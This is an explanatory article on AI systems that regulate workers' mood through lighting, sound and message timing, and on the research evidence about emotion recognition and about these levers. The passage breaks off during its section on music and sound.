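# Mood Regulation by AI-Run Workplaces and the Line Between Help and Covert Steering

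## What it means for a workplace to regulate mood

Software regulates mood in a workplace when it automatically adjusts the working environment in ways that change how people there feel. The things it can adjust, called levers, include lighting, background sound, the timing of messages and the tone of a digital assistant's writing. Some systems first estimate a worker's feelings from face, voice, body, typing or text, which is called emotion recognition. Others track only how much work gets done under each setting. Developers usually offer the technology as help with stress, fatigue or concentration. It can also be used to raise output by acting on people's feelings while hiding the stimulus, its effect or its purpose from them, which is called covert steering.

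Employers affected mood long before software did. According to research publicised by Maryland Smith (2018), the University of Maryland's business school, company practices, leaders and routines encourage certain feelings among staff whether or not anyone intends it. Office lighting is never neutral in its effect on mood, and a manager who sends out criticism at nine in the morning affects how somebody's day starts. Software can also measure mood, adjust conditions from minute to minute and desk to desk, and test which settings benefit the employer.

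### Feelings, and the size of a change in them

In *The Emerging Field of Emotion Regulation*, James Gross (1998) uses *affect* to cover both emotions and moods. An emotion is short and has an object, as when a support worker is angry at a customer's remark. A mood lasts longer and need not be about anything, as when the same worker feels flat all afternoon and could not say why. Gross takes a comparison from the American Psychiatric Association, in which mood is the climate and emotions are the weather. He also says that moods bias thinking more than they bias action. That probably makes moods more interesting to an employer than any single emotion, since a flash of irritation may spoil one call, while a mood affects the worker's judgement on every call of the shift.

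Two dimensions describe most feelings. Valence is how pleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how activated or calm the person is. *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories*, a review that follows the psychologist James Russell, places elation at high arousal and high pleasure, and anger at high arousal and displeasure. Calm, sadness and lethargy all involve low arousal, but only calm is pleasant. The two dimensions can vary independently at work. A brisk, alert team may be elated or frightened, and an observer can't tell which from the number of tasks it finishes.

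Experiments on mood use many different questionnaires, so researchers need a common unit to compare results. The standardised mean difference is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of scores within the groups. Suppose brighter light raises alertness in one office by 0.3 points on a scale where scores typically vary by 1 point, and in another office by 6 points on a scale where they vary by 20. The standardised mean difference is 0.3 in both offices. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person under the brighter light scores above about 62% of the people under ordinary light. Cochrane (2021), a network that reviews medical evidence, points out in its training slides that the calculation does not correct for the direction of the scales. If a high score means alertness on one scale and fatigue on another, the reviewer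 has to reverse one of them first.

### Regulating oneself and regulating someone else

Gross defines emotion regulation as everything people do, knowingly or not, to affect what emotions arise in them, at what moments, and how those emotions feel and show. His process model treats an emotion as a sequence in which a person is in a situation, attends to part of it, interprets that part, and responds. The sequence has five points at which to intervene. The middle column of the table draws on Gross's examples, and the right-hand column applies the idea to an office.

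| Point in the sequence | What a person might do | What workplace software might do |
|---|---|---|
| Situation selection | Take another route to avoid a neighbour who tells offensive jokes | Send an abusive customer's case to a different worker |
| Situation modification | Ask a neighbour to quieten a party at 3 a.m. | Dim the lights, or cover chatter with white noise |
| Attentional deployment | Get absorbed in gardening or rock climbing | Hold a discouraging message until the end of the shift |
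| Cognitive change | Treat failure at one goal as success at another | Have an assistant describe a lost case as good practice |
| Response modulation | Exercise, relax the muscles, drink | Prompt a breathing exercise |

Gross concedes that the points overlap, and holding back a message arguably changes the situation as well as the worker's attention. Light and sound are clearer cases of situation modification. *The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect* gives the example of a viewer who turns on the lights or mutes the sound during a frightening film, though that viewer knows why the lights came on. According to the summary in *Emotionally Intelligent People Use More High-Engagement and Less Low-Engagement Processes*, the theory also holds that regulation takes less effort and works better early in the sequence, which is when a building's controls act.

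Gross meant the model for people regulating their own emotions. He had earlier included attempts to influence other people's emotions, but by 1998 he regretted it because the wider usage mixed "two potentially quite different sets of motives, goals, and processes". His caution seems well placed for offices, since a worker and an employer can want different things from the worker's mood. Later psychologists nevertheless extended the model to regulating other people's emotions. *Extrinsic Emotion Regulation* (Nozaki and Mikolajczak, 2019) defines extrinsic regulation as action someone takes to change the course of another person's emotions.

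Under that definition, the regulator may make the other person feel worse, and may do so for selfish reasons. Nozaki and Mikolajczak imagine, for example, a student who makes relaxed teammates anxious on the eve of a debating competition to get a good grade. The regulator first identifies the other person's emotion, then selects a strategy, carries it out and monitors the result, stopping once the person has reached the desired state.

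The definition does require a goal, though. Someone who arrives cheerful and happens to lift a friend's spirits has spread an emotion without regulating one. This requirement is harder to apply to software. A program designed to calm people plainly meets it. But a program designed to raise output might end up calming or alarming people because calm or alarmed people finish more work. Its documents contain no goal about feelings. Whether it pursues one in practice depends on what it has learned to do, which nobody can determine from its instructions alone.

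### The control loop

Engineers describe automatic regulation as a feedback loop. A drowsiness controller from Japan is a good example because its designers published the whole mechanism. *Model Predictive Control of Shallow Drowsiness* (Kogo, Tsujikawa and colleagues, 2019), from a project of the electronics company NEC and the air-conditioning maker Daikin, describes a system meant to keep office workers alert by adjusting temperature and light. Drowsiness is not strictly a mood, but it is a state of low arousal.

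1. Sense. A webcam on each worker's monitor records eyelid movement, while sensors on the desk record temperature and brightness.
2. Infer. Software turns the eyelid movement into a drowsiness level between 1 (awake) and 5 (eyelids closing, head tilting).
3. Choose a setting. A statistical model predicts how drowsy each worker will be over the next hour under different schedules of temperature and light, and the server picks the best schedule.
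4. Observe the result. Fifteen minutes later the sensors supply fresh readings.
5. Update. The server computes a new schedule from those readings. In a system that learns, it would also revise the prediction model.

The server treats a schedule as best if it minimises average predicted drowsiness, (1/WT) Σᵢ Σₜ D(i,t), where D(i,t) is the predicted drowsiness of worker i in time step t, W is the number of workers and T is the number of time steps. It also caps the combined departure from a comfortable temperature (26 °C) and brightness (600 lux). Because the average covers everyone in the room, the best schedule can still make one person drowsier.

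Kogo and colleagues tried the system on temporary staff doing a real job, rating the drowsiness of faces in ten-second video clips. In September 2018, five workers rated 8.3% more clips per hour when the controller adjusted both air conditioning and light than when settings were constant (p = 0.052, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance). In December, with six workers, the increase was 8.0% (p = 0.076). Results varied considerably between workers, with one speeding up by 18.4% in September and another slowing by 5.2% in December.

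Oddly, the webcam estimate of drowsiness barely changed under the controller in September, from 1.72 to 1.70, and rose slightly in December. Kogo and colleagues suggest that the measurement was too coarse, that a tiny improvement may be enough to speed up work, and that dry December air may have made people blink more. These explanations are possible, but temperature and light may also have sped people up in some other way. The conditions ran mostly in blocks of several days, so unrecorded differences between the weeks could also explain the faster work. The trial therefore offers weak evidence that the controller raised output, and almost none that it did so by reducing drowsiness, as designed. The workers had consented and knew that temperature and light would vary, but the experimenters did not tell them when the settings changed or how their performance might change.

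### Schedules, rules and systems that learn

The oldest form of the technology, background music, has no feedback loop. Thomas Edison ran phonograph "mood tests" in factories in 1915 to see how far music masked noise and raised morale, as Cabinet (2002) recounts. The inventor George Squier later worked out how to send music over power lines, and the resulting business, Wired Radio, took the name Muzak in 1934, according to EBSCO's *Squier Founds Muzak*. Its best-known product for workplaces was Stimulus Progression, which Urbanomic's *Muzak and the Working Dead* dates to the late 1940s. Programmers arranged songs in fifteen-minute blocks separated by silence. Each block began subdued and grew more stimulating, so that the music would become livelier as the average worker's energy fell. Mood Media's *Stimulus Progression*, a page in the online Muzak archive, describes the intended effect as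 relief from boredom and melancholy, and mentions studies showing higher productivity and morale. The evidence came largely from Muzak itself. Its headline figure, a 9.1% rise in productivity, rested on studies the company had commissioned, as Skeptoid notes.

Stimulus Progression was a fixed schedule of music. Everyone heard the same sequence, whether or not they were tired, and anyone could check the playlist to see what would play at three o'clock.

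A reactive rule uses information about the person, such as "If estimated drowsiness passes 3, brighten the lamp." This kind of rule is also easy to inspect, although it depends on how good the estimate is. The Japanese controller predicts drowsiness, so it can act before anyone reaches a threshold. Its designers fitted the drowsiness model to data from more than fifty people and wrote down in advance what the system should minimise.

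A learning system changes its own behaviour in response to results. Its designers specify what counts as success and which settings it can change, and it learns from data which settings to use in a given worker's circumstances. This can be an advantage, because people differ (the drowsiness trial is a small example) and no designer could write a good rule for each of them. But the finished policy may also contain patterns that no one chose or has noticed.

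### The office controller

The office controller is an invented example of the learning case. A company employs 200 customer support workers. An AI system controls their lighting, their background sound, and when they receive non-urgent messages, such as newsletters, survey results or a manager's comments on last week's calls. Urgent messages arrive immediately. The system learns to increase its reward, which is the number of cases closed.

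At first the controller has no information about which settings help. It brightens the lighting at half the desks on some afternoons and holds managers' comments until four o'clock on others, then compares the number of cases closed under each setting. If workers close 5.0 cases an hour when critical comments arrive in the morning and 5.2 when they arrive late, the controller starts holding comments more often. After some months it has a policy, which assigns to each observable state x (the hour, the length of the queue, a worker's recent pace) the setting s with the highest expected number of closed cases, E[C | x, s].

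That expression has no term for feelings, but they may still explain the gap between 5.0 and 5.2, since a person who has just read criticism may work worse for an hour or two. This can happen even if the controller has no camera and doesn't estimate anyone's mood.

The company could also have kept the same lamps, speakers and message queue but chosen a different reward, such as the workers' own ratings of their day. *Mediated Atmospheres* (Zhao, Azaria and Paradiso, 2017) describes a planned loop that its designers could likewise aim at productivity, collaboration, health or wellbeing.

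### How much of this exists

Zhao and colleagues built a room at the MIT Media Lab with computer-controlled lamps, sound, and a wide projection surface in front of the desk. The room had more than thirty scenes, including beaches, forests, cafés and train rides, and sensors recorded heart rhythm and facial features. In a study with 29 people, the scenes affected both what participants reported and how their bodies responded. The team left a controller that learned from individual responses to future work.

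The next year, the laboratory's *Smart office uses biosensors and machine learning to optimize individual work environments* (MIT Media Lab, 2018) described a second study, with nine people and 33 scenes, in which sensors drove the choice of scene. Users could also control the room with a map whose directions were focus and restoration, without thinking about lamps or speakers. The account calls the concept a long way from market. The obstacles it names include measuring the effect during real work without burdening the worker, and giving colleagues who share a room separate atmospheres. Both apply equally to the office controller.

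Language models have since made the sensing part much easier to build. In April 2026, *Emotive Architectures* (Vartziotis, Vartziotis and colleagues, 2026) presented the Adaptive Workpod, a home workspace in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, takes in speech through an open microphone, posture and gaze through a webcam and, optionally, browser activity. When a worker says, "I'm feeling a bit drowsy", the model recommends cooler, brighter light and a two-minute stretch. After two consecutive five-minute visits to social media, it recommends blocking the sites and playing white noise.

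It is less clear how much the Workpod changes the room on its own. One passage describes motors and lamps making the changes, but the worked examples are mainly recommendations and prompts, and the conclusion leaves "enabling actuation" to future development. On that reading, the worker still decides whether the light changes, so the Workpod is closer to an adviser than a controller. The paper gives no participant count or comparison group for its reported results (such as a one-point drop in stress within three minutes), so they illustrate the intended behaviour rather than measure an effect.

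Other projects are at an earlier stage. In *Designing an adaptive room for captivating the collective consciousness from internal states*, Vaca-Narvaja, Leo-Orozco and colleagues (2024) proposed a meeting room where cameras would read people's faces and pulse, and a neural network would adjust projections, light, sound and temperature in response. They call the room conjectural and give no results from users. In *Towards Smart Workplaces*, Wu, Cmentowski and colleagues (2026) asked 26 members of university workgroups about the idea of a "mood-aware" workspace. The participants wanted any such technology to preserve their privacy and autonomy.

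Large technology firms have filed patents, mostly on the sensing half of the loop. The Irish Times listed several in August 2026: Microsoft's covers recording body language and expressions in meetings, Amazon's and Nvidia's cover inferring emotion from voice or other audio, and Meta's covers a wearable device that analyses the wearer's emotions from their voice and surroundings. Most patents never become products. WeWork, the office-rental company, reached the prototype stage with a system that scored workers' moods by camera. An uncomfortable smile was enough to get a high score, and the plan did not go ahead.

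Nearly two-thirds of large US companies already monitor their staff's location, keystrokes, messages, screenshots or some other activity, according to an estimate by the consulting firm Gartner cited in the Irish Times. Most of this monitoring records activity rather than feelings, although one start-up, Imentiv AI, offers to read emotions from the faces and voices of job candidates. Programmable lamps and background music are ordinary purchases. A company that has these, along with activity monitoring and a central message system, already owns most of the parts of the office controller. It would still need software to connect them, and it would have to decide what that software should maximise.

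## Tools that read emotion at work

The office controller can work without any estimate of how people feel. Other workplace software does produce such estimates, using a camera, microphone, wristband, keyboard or the text of messages, and a company could feed them into the controller. How useful they would be depends on how the software produces them.

### From a signal to a label

*Artificial Intelligence for Emotion Regulation at Work* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) divides these systems into three stages. Sensing collects data, mapping uses the data to estimate a feeling, and acting responds to the estimate, perhaps by suggesting a break. During mapping, software cuts a recording into short windows and summarises each one with a few numbers, called features. A classifier trained on examples labelled with feelings such as "angry" or "calm" then estimates the feeling from these features.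 Neural networks can also work directly from the raw recording, without hand-designed features.

| Signal | Typical features | Connection the classifier may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Pitch, loudness, duration, small irregularities in the sound | Pitch and loudness rise with arousal |
| Face | Positions of facial landmarks, movements of particular muscles | Raised cheeks and lip corners suggest happiness |
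| Heart | Time between beats, and how much that time varies | Less variation suggests stress |
| Skin | Slow changes and quick jumps in electrical conductance | Sweating under stress raises conductance |
| Typing | Speed, pressure, use of the backspace key | Slower typing may accompany sadness |
| Text | Counts of emotional words, or a language model's reading of the passage | "Furious" suggests anger |

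Engineers usually rescale heart, skin and typing features for each person, because a pulse that is normal for one worker would be a sign of alarm in another.

What an emotion-reading tool learns to predict depends on where its training labels come from. Researchers may hire actors to perform emotions, or show volunteers a sad film and label the recordings "sad". They may prompt people during the day to report how they feel, or pay strangers to look at photographs and name the emotion. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that research on expressions has mixed up separate questions: what a face does during an emotion, how accurately observers infer the emotion, and how observers react to the face whatever the person feels. A classifier trained on strangers' judgements may predict those judgements very well and still be wrong about what the person in the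 photograph felt.

These tools often output a set of probabilities, and may do so many times a second. Face software might give a video frame 0.3 for anger, 0.25 for sadness and small values for every other emotion. A dashboard that shows only the top label would report the worker as angry. Some systems instead estimate valence and arousal, or a single level of stress.

### Products and prototypes

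Customer service is an obvious market for these tools because it involves so much emotional labour, the effort of managing one's feelings, and the display of them, to meet a job's demands. Workers can do this by surface acting, which means showing a feeling they don't have, or by deep acting, which means trying to feel it. Someone who types a warm apology to a customer who has just insulted them is probably surface acting.

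Employers also have a commercial reason to care about emotion. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba in which an AI agent handled customer chats first and a human worker could then take over. The paper reports that workers put less effort into resolving a chat once it had become heavily emotional.

The call-centre software CallFinder analyses the emotions of customers and staff during calls, according to *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (2025), an article in the magazine Interactions by Nazanin Andalibi of the University of Michigan. Lee and colleagues describe systems that coach staff during calls with a live display of the customer's emotion. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which software altered the pitch of customers' voices and workers reported significantly less stress.

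*ProxyLLM* (Jo and Seo, 2025) applies the same idea to text. Its browser extension uses a language model to soften the tone of a customer's message while keeping whatever the worker has to act on. In Gross's terms, both tools modify the situation before the worker reacts to it. They may also disadvantage the customer. Lee and colleagues point out that staff who never encounter the anger may not realize how upset the customer is.

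Other products score the tone of messages in Slack or email and report changes in a team's mood. Green (2026), in *Employee listening*, found that specialists disagree about how far these scores can replace staff surveys. Anna Tavis of New York University considers surveys noisy snapshots and expects data from communication systems to take over much of their work. Robin Erickson of the Conference Board, a business research group, thinks such data can show a pattern but can't explain it. A team's messages may become more negative because of its workload, its manager or a reorganisation, and someone has to ask the team to find out which.

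IBM's *The workplace learns to feel* describes an assistant, still being tested in office meetings, that tracks slumped posture and drifting eye contact. If the team seems to be losing interest, the assistant may suggest a change of pace.

Language models can also support the worker directly. *AI on My Shoulder* (Das Swain, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes Care-Pilot, an assistant for service staff dealing with rude clients. When a chat turns hostile, it sends the worker an empathetic message and suggests a less upsetting way to interpret the client's behaviour, which Gross would call cognitive change. In one test, 143 service workers rated its messages alongside messages written by people, and found Care-Pilot's empathy more sincere and more actionable. Another 20 used it in a simulation and said it helped them avoid negative thinking and see the client as a human being. These results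 are encouraging, but neither test followed workers through weeks of real complaints.

The empathy seems to contribute to the benefit. Hanqiu Li and Margaret Shih found that a chatbot coaching people through workplace anger was more effective when it also validated their feelings, the UCLA Anderson Review reports. But a written handbook can be better than a conversation with an AI in some respects. In *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 267 people a purpose-built AI coach called Trucey, ordinary ChatGPT or a written handbook. Trucey reduced fear slightly more than ChatGPT did (standardised mean difference 0.23). The handbook scored higher than both on usability and on how empowered people felt. Participants liked being able to read all of it and return to it at their own pace.

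Accuracy matters more when a camera is used to estimate workers' moods than it does for Care-Pilot or Trucey. Workers who open either of those tools can read what it writes and ignore it, but workers under a camera usually can't see the estimate of their mood, let alone correct it.

### The dispute over faces

Many face-reading products assume that particular expressions reveal particular emotions, such as a scowl for anger or a smile for happiness. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for this assumption for six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They asked whether the expected face is reliable (angry people usually scowl), whether it is specific (people who aren't angry rarely scowl), and whether both patterns hold across cultures and situations.

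A meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants to measure how reliably facial expressions accompany emotions. The correlation between the strength of the expected expression and the measure of emotion averaged 0.31, so one accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in the other. The full expected expression appeared in only 22% of emotional events, so software that relied on it would miss nearly four in five.

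Specificity is harder to judge because most studies did not report how often a facial expression appears without the emotion. An employer would need that number to know how many false alarms to expect. For example, people can produce the supposedly genuine smile, with wrinkles at the corners of the eyes, when they are not happy.

No pattern of heart, skin or brain activity has so far reliably identified any single emotion across studies. Barrett and colleagues report, for example, that skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same during anger, and that it also rises during other emotions.

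Actors don't follow the stereotypes either, which is a problem for any classifier trained on performed emotions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios covering 13 categories of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise had facial expressions that were even moderately reliable and specific.

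Other psychologists think Barrett and colleagues tested too crude a version of the idea. In a companion article, Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner argued that people express more than 20 emotions, using the voice and body as well as the face, in ways that vary with culture and situation. The Association for Psychological Science's *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* summarises their view that sorting photographs into six emotion categories leaves out most of the information, which machine learning on much larger datasets could recover.

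For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, researchers recorded people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to 2,185 evocative videos. The average facial response to a video predicted viewers' average reported feeling with "remarkable accuracy", in the paper's words, but individuals varied a great deal.

These results are compatible with the low figures in the earlier review. Averaging over many viewers removes most individual differences and leaves the response they share. A manager looking at one support worker has no such average, and most office tasks provoke weaker feelings than a video chosen to provoke them.

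### Comparing the software with the worker

In *I Didn't Know I Looked Angry*, Kaur, McDuff and colleagues (2022) compared software readings of emotion with workers' own reports in real offices. Fifteen employees of a large technology company worked for a day in front of a webcam connected to emotion-recognition software. About every half hour, they also wrote down how they felt. This produced 215 pairs of diary entries and software readings, which the researchers sorted into positive, neutral and negative.

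The two agreed 35.4% of the time. Random guessing among three options would be right 33.3% of the time. The software classified facial expressions with about 87% accuracy, so its makers could truthfully have advertised a high figure.

Participants explained some of the software's misreadings. It had recorded one participant's yawns as "surprise" throughout the day. Another, who was short and sat well back from the screen, looked up at it in a way that the software classified as anger. For 11 of the 15, the strongest reading was neutral all day, since people rarely change expression while working on a spreadsheet.

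Kaur and colleagues raised the agreement to 58.6% by looking for departures from each person's usual expression and adding data on computer activity. If someone was typing hard and leaning in, the researchers changed a negative or neutral reading to positive, because participants had said they looked grim when absorbed in their work. That rule came partly from interviews with the same 15 people, so agreement would probably be lower in any other office.

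Oddly, when participants saw the software's readings plotted alongside their diaries the next day, they judged 85% of the points accurate. They may have been rating how well the software described their faces and activity, and many had expected it to fail. A manager could still easily find a similar chart convincing.

Agreement can be higher elsewhere. *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor*, which concerns tutoring software, reports an average agreement of 75.6% between face-reading software and self-reports after the researchers grouped similar emotions. Agreement ranged from 84% for happiness to 7% for surprise. Skin conductance agreed with self-reports only 41% of the time.

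*MindMirror* (2026), a newer prototype that offers support to digital workers based on their apparent state, tested its face recogniser on 6,767 images labelled with seven emotions. Like the 87% figure, this kind of test measures agreement with the labels and can't show whether a worker at a desk feels what the label says.

In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026) had twenty participants talk to a humanoid robot. The emotions that face software detected differed significantly from those the participants reported. People listened with serious, concentrated faces even when they were enjoying themselves, which the researchers call a "poker face" effect. A language model that analysed what participants had said was significantly more reliable than the face software.

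The language model may have had an advantage, however, because the same AI service conducted the conversation and analysed it, and the robot was instructed to evoke a chosen emotion without naming it. Text could also be a less reliable guide to emotion in a support office than in a laboratory chat. Support workers are expected to be polite, so their messages to customers may remain friendly on a terrible day.

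The longest workplace record comes from a Chinese technology company, where four ceiling cameras recorded the expressions of 49 consenting staff over 30 months, producing 733,780 readings (Sun, 2025, *WELD*). The classifier gave "angry" an average probability of 0.194, about four times what Sun expected from standard Western image collections. Sun attributes this to a bias against neutral Asian faces. That is plausible, but the project collected no self-reports to confirm it, and Sun also reports that engineers had fine-tuned the classifier on Asian faces.

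Sun also tested whether expressions in a person's first 30 days could predict who would leave the company. One model scored 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but people with short careers at the company differed from the others in ways that made the task artificially easy. When Sun used a method that accounted for how long each person had been at risk of leaving, the score fell to 0.52. An employer who saw only the first score might have treated gloomy-looking recruits as about to resign.

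### Why most alarms can be wrong

Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms if the state it looks for is uncommon. Suppose workers are stressed in 10% of moments, and a detector is right 80% of the time both when they are stressed and when they aren't. Out of 1,000 moments, 100 are stressful and the detector catches 80 of them. It also raises a false alarm in 20% of the other 900, which is 180. Only 80 of its 260 alarms are correct:

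P(stressed | alarm) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

If the office controller used this detector to check each of its 200 workers every ten minutes through an eight-hour shift, it would make 9,600 checks. About 2,500 would produce an alarm, and more than 1,700 of those alarms would be for workers who were not stressed. Raising the accuracy to 95% would make about 68% of alarms correct, which is far better but still a poor basis for a conversation with a particular employee.

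The same detector may be more useful for a whole team. If p is the true share of stressful moments, the share of checks that trigger an alarm is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p. If p doubles from 10% to 20%, alarms rise from 26% of checks to 32%. A manager could notice the change without knowing which alarms were right.

This works only if the detector's error rates stay the same. A software update can make a team appear happier. In Sun's office, a change in the measurement software accounted for 7.6% of the variation in daily valence, more than twice as much as the day of the week did.

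### Acting for the sensor

People who know that software is assessing their feelings may change how they express them. For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 US workers, who saw the technology as a deep violation of privacy. The researchers concluded that it could enforce emotional labour by checking whether staff display the right feelings. It could also add to that labour, because workers may put on an expression to keep their real feelings private.

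Corvite and colleagues surveyed 395 US adults about hypothetical uses of emotion recognition at work. According to Andalibi, who also worked on the study, a third saw no benefit to themselves as employees. Others saw some benefit but expected anxiety, lost autonomy and worse performance, partly because trying to get favourable readings would distract them from their work. In separate research interviews, 14 job seekers who had been through emotion-scored job interviews described similar pressure to display feelings in ways that felt unnatural.

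The survey measured what people expected, and the interview samples were small, so this evidence doesn't establish how much performance suffers. But the proposed mechanism is plausible. A support worker already has to sound pleasant to customers. With a camera on the desk, the same worker also has to look pleasant between calls, and the employer can learn even less from the resulting smiles. WeWork's prototype gave high scores to uncomfortable smiles, so it would have rewarded this behavior.

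Workers don't necessarily object to the measurement. Most of Kaur and colleagues' participants found their charts interesting and wanted something similar for their own use, but one said they would not install the software unless they alone could see the data. The European Union prohibits most emotion recognition at work, but software can still affect mood when its emotion labels are inaccurate or legally restricted.

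### Steering without a correct label

Suppose the company connects the office controller to face software that mistakes yawns for surprise. At first the controller brightens the lamp after only some "surprise" readings. People close more cases when the light gets brighter, so the controller starts brightening the lamp after every such reading. The policy works even though the label is wrong each time, because a yawn predicts slow work and a sleepy person may respond to light.

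The controller uses the emotion label as one more part of the observable state x in E[C | x, s]. An engineer could rename "surprise" as "signal 7" without changing any of the controller's decisions. The controller could also do without the camera and learn to respond to slower typing or longer pauses between cases, which might predict the same slump. An employer could therefore say truthfully that its system does not recognise emotions, even though the system makes people calmer, more alert or more anxious whenever that helps to close cases.

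## Changing mood with light, sound and the timing of messages

The office controller can use light, sound and message timing to steer people only if these change how people feel or work. Researchers have tested all three on office workers, students and hospital doctors, and most of the effects on mood are small. Some are negative, which matters if a system makes the same change for 200 people at once.

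### Light

Besides the rods and cones used for seeing, the retina has a small set of light-sensitive cells containing melanopsin, a pigment that responds most strongly to blue light with a wavelength of about 480 nanometres. These cells send signals to the brain's master clock, which keeps sleeping and waking on a 24-hour cycle. *Impacts of Dynamic LED Lighting on the Well-Being and Experience* (Zhang, Campanella and colleagues, 2020) reports that the cells also interact with the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. Light could therefore affect mood directly, or indirectly by making people more alert or changing how they sleep.

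A brighter or bluer lamp stimulates melanopsin more. Manufacturers describe the tint of white light by its colour temperature, in kelvin (K). The scale runs opposite to everyday language, so "warm" yellowish light is around 3,000 K, ordinary office light about 4,000 K, and "cool" bluish light above 5,000 K. Many researchers now prefer melanopic lux, which weights light by how strongly it stimulates melanopsin. Stefani, Schöllhorn and Münch (2024) point out in *Towards an evidence-based integrative lighting score* that experts recommend at least 250 melanopic lux at the eye during the day, and that many workplaces fall short most of the time.

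A bright lamp might wake up a miserable worker without cheering them up at all, so the better trials measure alertness and mood separately.

In the best-known office trial, *Blue-enriched white light in the workplace improves self-reported alertness* (Viola et al., 2008), 104 workers on two floors of an English workplace spent four weeks under very blue white light (17,000 K) and four weeks under ordinary white light (4,000 K). The two floors had the lights in opposite orders. The 94 workers in the analysis rated their own alertness, concentration, performance, sleep and mood as better under the bluer light, and their irritability as lower.

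Participants could see the colour of the light they worked under, so the researchers also adjusted for what participants expected it to do. The effects on alertness, performance and irritability were still statistically significant after this adjustment. Positive mood is not listed among the effects that remained significant, so some of the improvement in mood may have come from participants expecting the lamps to help.

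Cochrane's *Workplace lighting for improving alertness and mood in daytime workers* found only five trials available by January 2018, with 282 participants in total. In the two that compared cool-white light with standard lighting, workers were less sleepy under cool-white light, with a pooled standardised mean difference of −0.69 (95% confidence interval −1.28 to −0.10). The true effect could therefore be very large or close to zero.

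The reviewers had only one trial that measured the effect of cool-white light on mood, almost certainly the English one, with 94 participants. They calculated that positive mood rose by 2.08 points on a scale from 10 to 50, with a confidence interval from −0.1 to 4.26. Negative mood did not clearly change. They rated all the evidence on cool-white light as very low quality, and industry had sponsored both trials of it. Another trial, with 25 people, found better mood among those who wore glasses that gave off blue-enriched light for half an hour a day, but the reviewers put little trust in that result either.

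Stefani and colleagues summarise a later meta-analysis by Mu and colleagues, which covered 19 daytime studies and found smaller gains. Light above 5,000 K improved self-rated alertness by 0.37 standard deviations compared with light below 3,000 K, and improved objective measures of alertness by about the same amount.

The same summary covers two reviews of light and mood. Nixon and colleagues found no significant link between mood and any measure of how strongly light stimulated the eye's receptors, including melanopic lux, but longer exposure and morning exposure were associated with better mood. Xiao and colleagues found that bright light was associated with better mood in the morning and worse mood in the afternoon. If that pattern is real, a controller that brightened the office after lunch to speed up tired workers could also make them slightly unhappier.

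Imitating daylight has not helped much either. For *Effects of nature-adapted lighting solutions (“Virtual Sky”)*, Schöllhorn, Deuring and colleagues (2023) built a luminous ceiling and had eighteen healthy, well-rested young men each spend three eight-hour days under it, a week apart: one with ordinary light, one with a still, bluish, cloudy sky and one with moving clouds. The light made no significant difference to sleepiness, reaction times, memory or overall mood. Participants did feel less tense under the moving clouds, by 0.36 standard deviations compared with ordinary light. The sample was too small to rule out small effects on the other measures, and the researchers tested so many outcomes that the one benefit they found needs to be replicated.

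Zhang and colleagues followed 15 people for four months as they did their normal jobs in a laboratory fitted out as an open-plan office. In some months the lighting stayed constant, and in others it was brighter and bluer in the morning and faded during the afternoon. Mood improved slightly under the changing light, while stress and self-rated productivity stayed the same. Under one of the two changing schedules, people slept about 32 minutes less a night. Everyone went through the schedules at the same time, so the season or the workload may be partly responsible for these differences. If the lighting did cause the lost sleep, a controller that only counts closed cases would not detect it.

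Melanopsin probably doesn't fully explain how light affects alertness. Bjerrum, Visted and colleagues (2025), in *Light of both high and low melanopic illuminance improves alertness and attention*, tested 39 young adults in Bergen, Norway, on four mornings, under blue, red, bright cool-white and dim light. In a five-minute reaction test, participants averaged about 0.9 lapses of attention under the blue or red light and 1.5 under the dim light. The red light had about the same effect as the blue, even though it measured less than 4 melanopic lux and the blue more than 1,400.

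The bright white light was the only one of the three that an office could plausibly install, and it gave no significant benefit after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The Bergen paper reports reaction times and attention, but it doesn't show whether the light affected mood.

Siraji, Kalavally and colleagues (2022) reviewed 59 studies in *Effects of Daytime Electric Light Exposure on Human Alertness* and found that how much a person gains from light also depends on how tired they are and the time of day. *Human-Centric Lighting*, a guide to lighting design, warns that well-rested people may gain very little in the daytime and that results from simple attention tests may not carry over to real work.

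Light can change mood in some people. Doctors have long treated seasonal and other depression with scheduled exposure to lamps much brighter than office lights. For healthy people who work during the day, trials support a modest effect on alertness and no dependable effect on mood.

### Sound

Music can change both valence and arousal within minutes. According to arousal-mood theory, music sometimes helps people think because listeners who become livelier and more cheerful perform better for a while. Psychologists developed the theory for music that people hear before a task and have since applied it to background music.

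The theory's prediction depends on how aroused the listener already is. Performance tends to peak at moderate arousal, so a fast song may help someone bored by routine cases but hurt someone already rushing to clear a queue.

*Effects of music advertised to support focus on mood and processing speed* (Orpella, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of commercial focus music on 196 people online. One group heard "work flow" tracks from a music therapy app, which had a strong beat and simple harmonies. Another heard a streaming service's "deep focus" playlist, which was slower and sparser. A third group heard chart hits, and a fourth heard simulated office noise. Participants listened for ten minutes and spent six of them reporting the direction of an arrow while ignoring the symbols on either side of it.

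Mood improved only in the group that heard the work flow music, whose change in mood was 0.83 standard deviations better than the deep focus group's and 0.97 better than the office noise group's. The work flow group also got faster as the task went on, by roughly 30 milliseconds over 72 trials, while the other groups slowed down, though accuracy did not differ between the groups.

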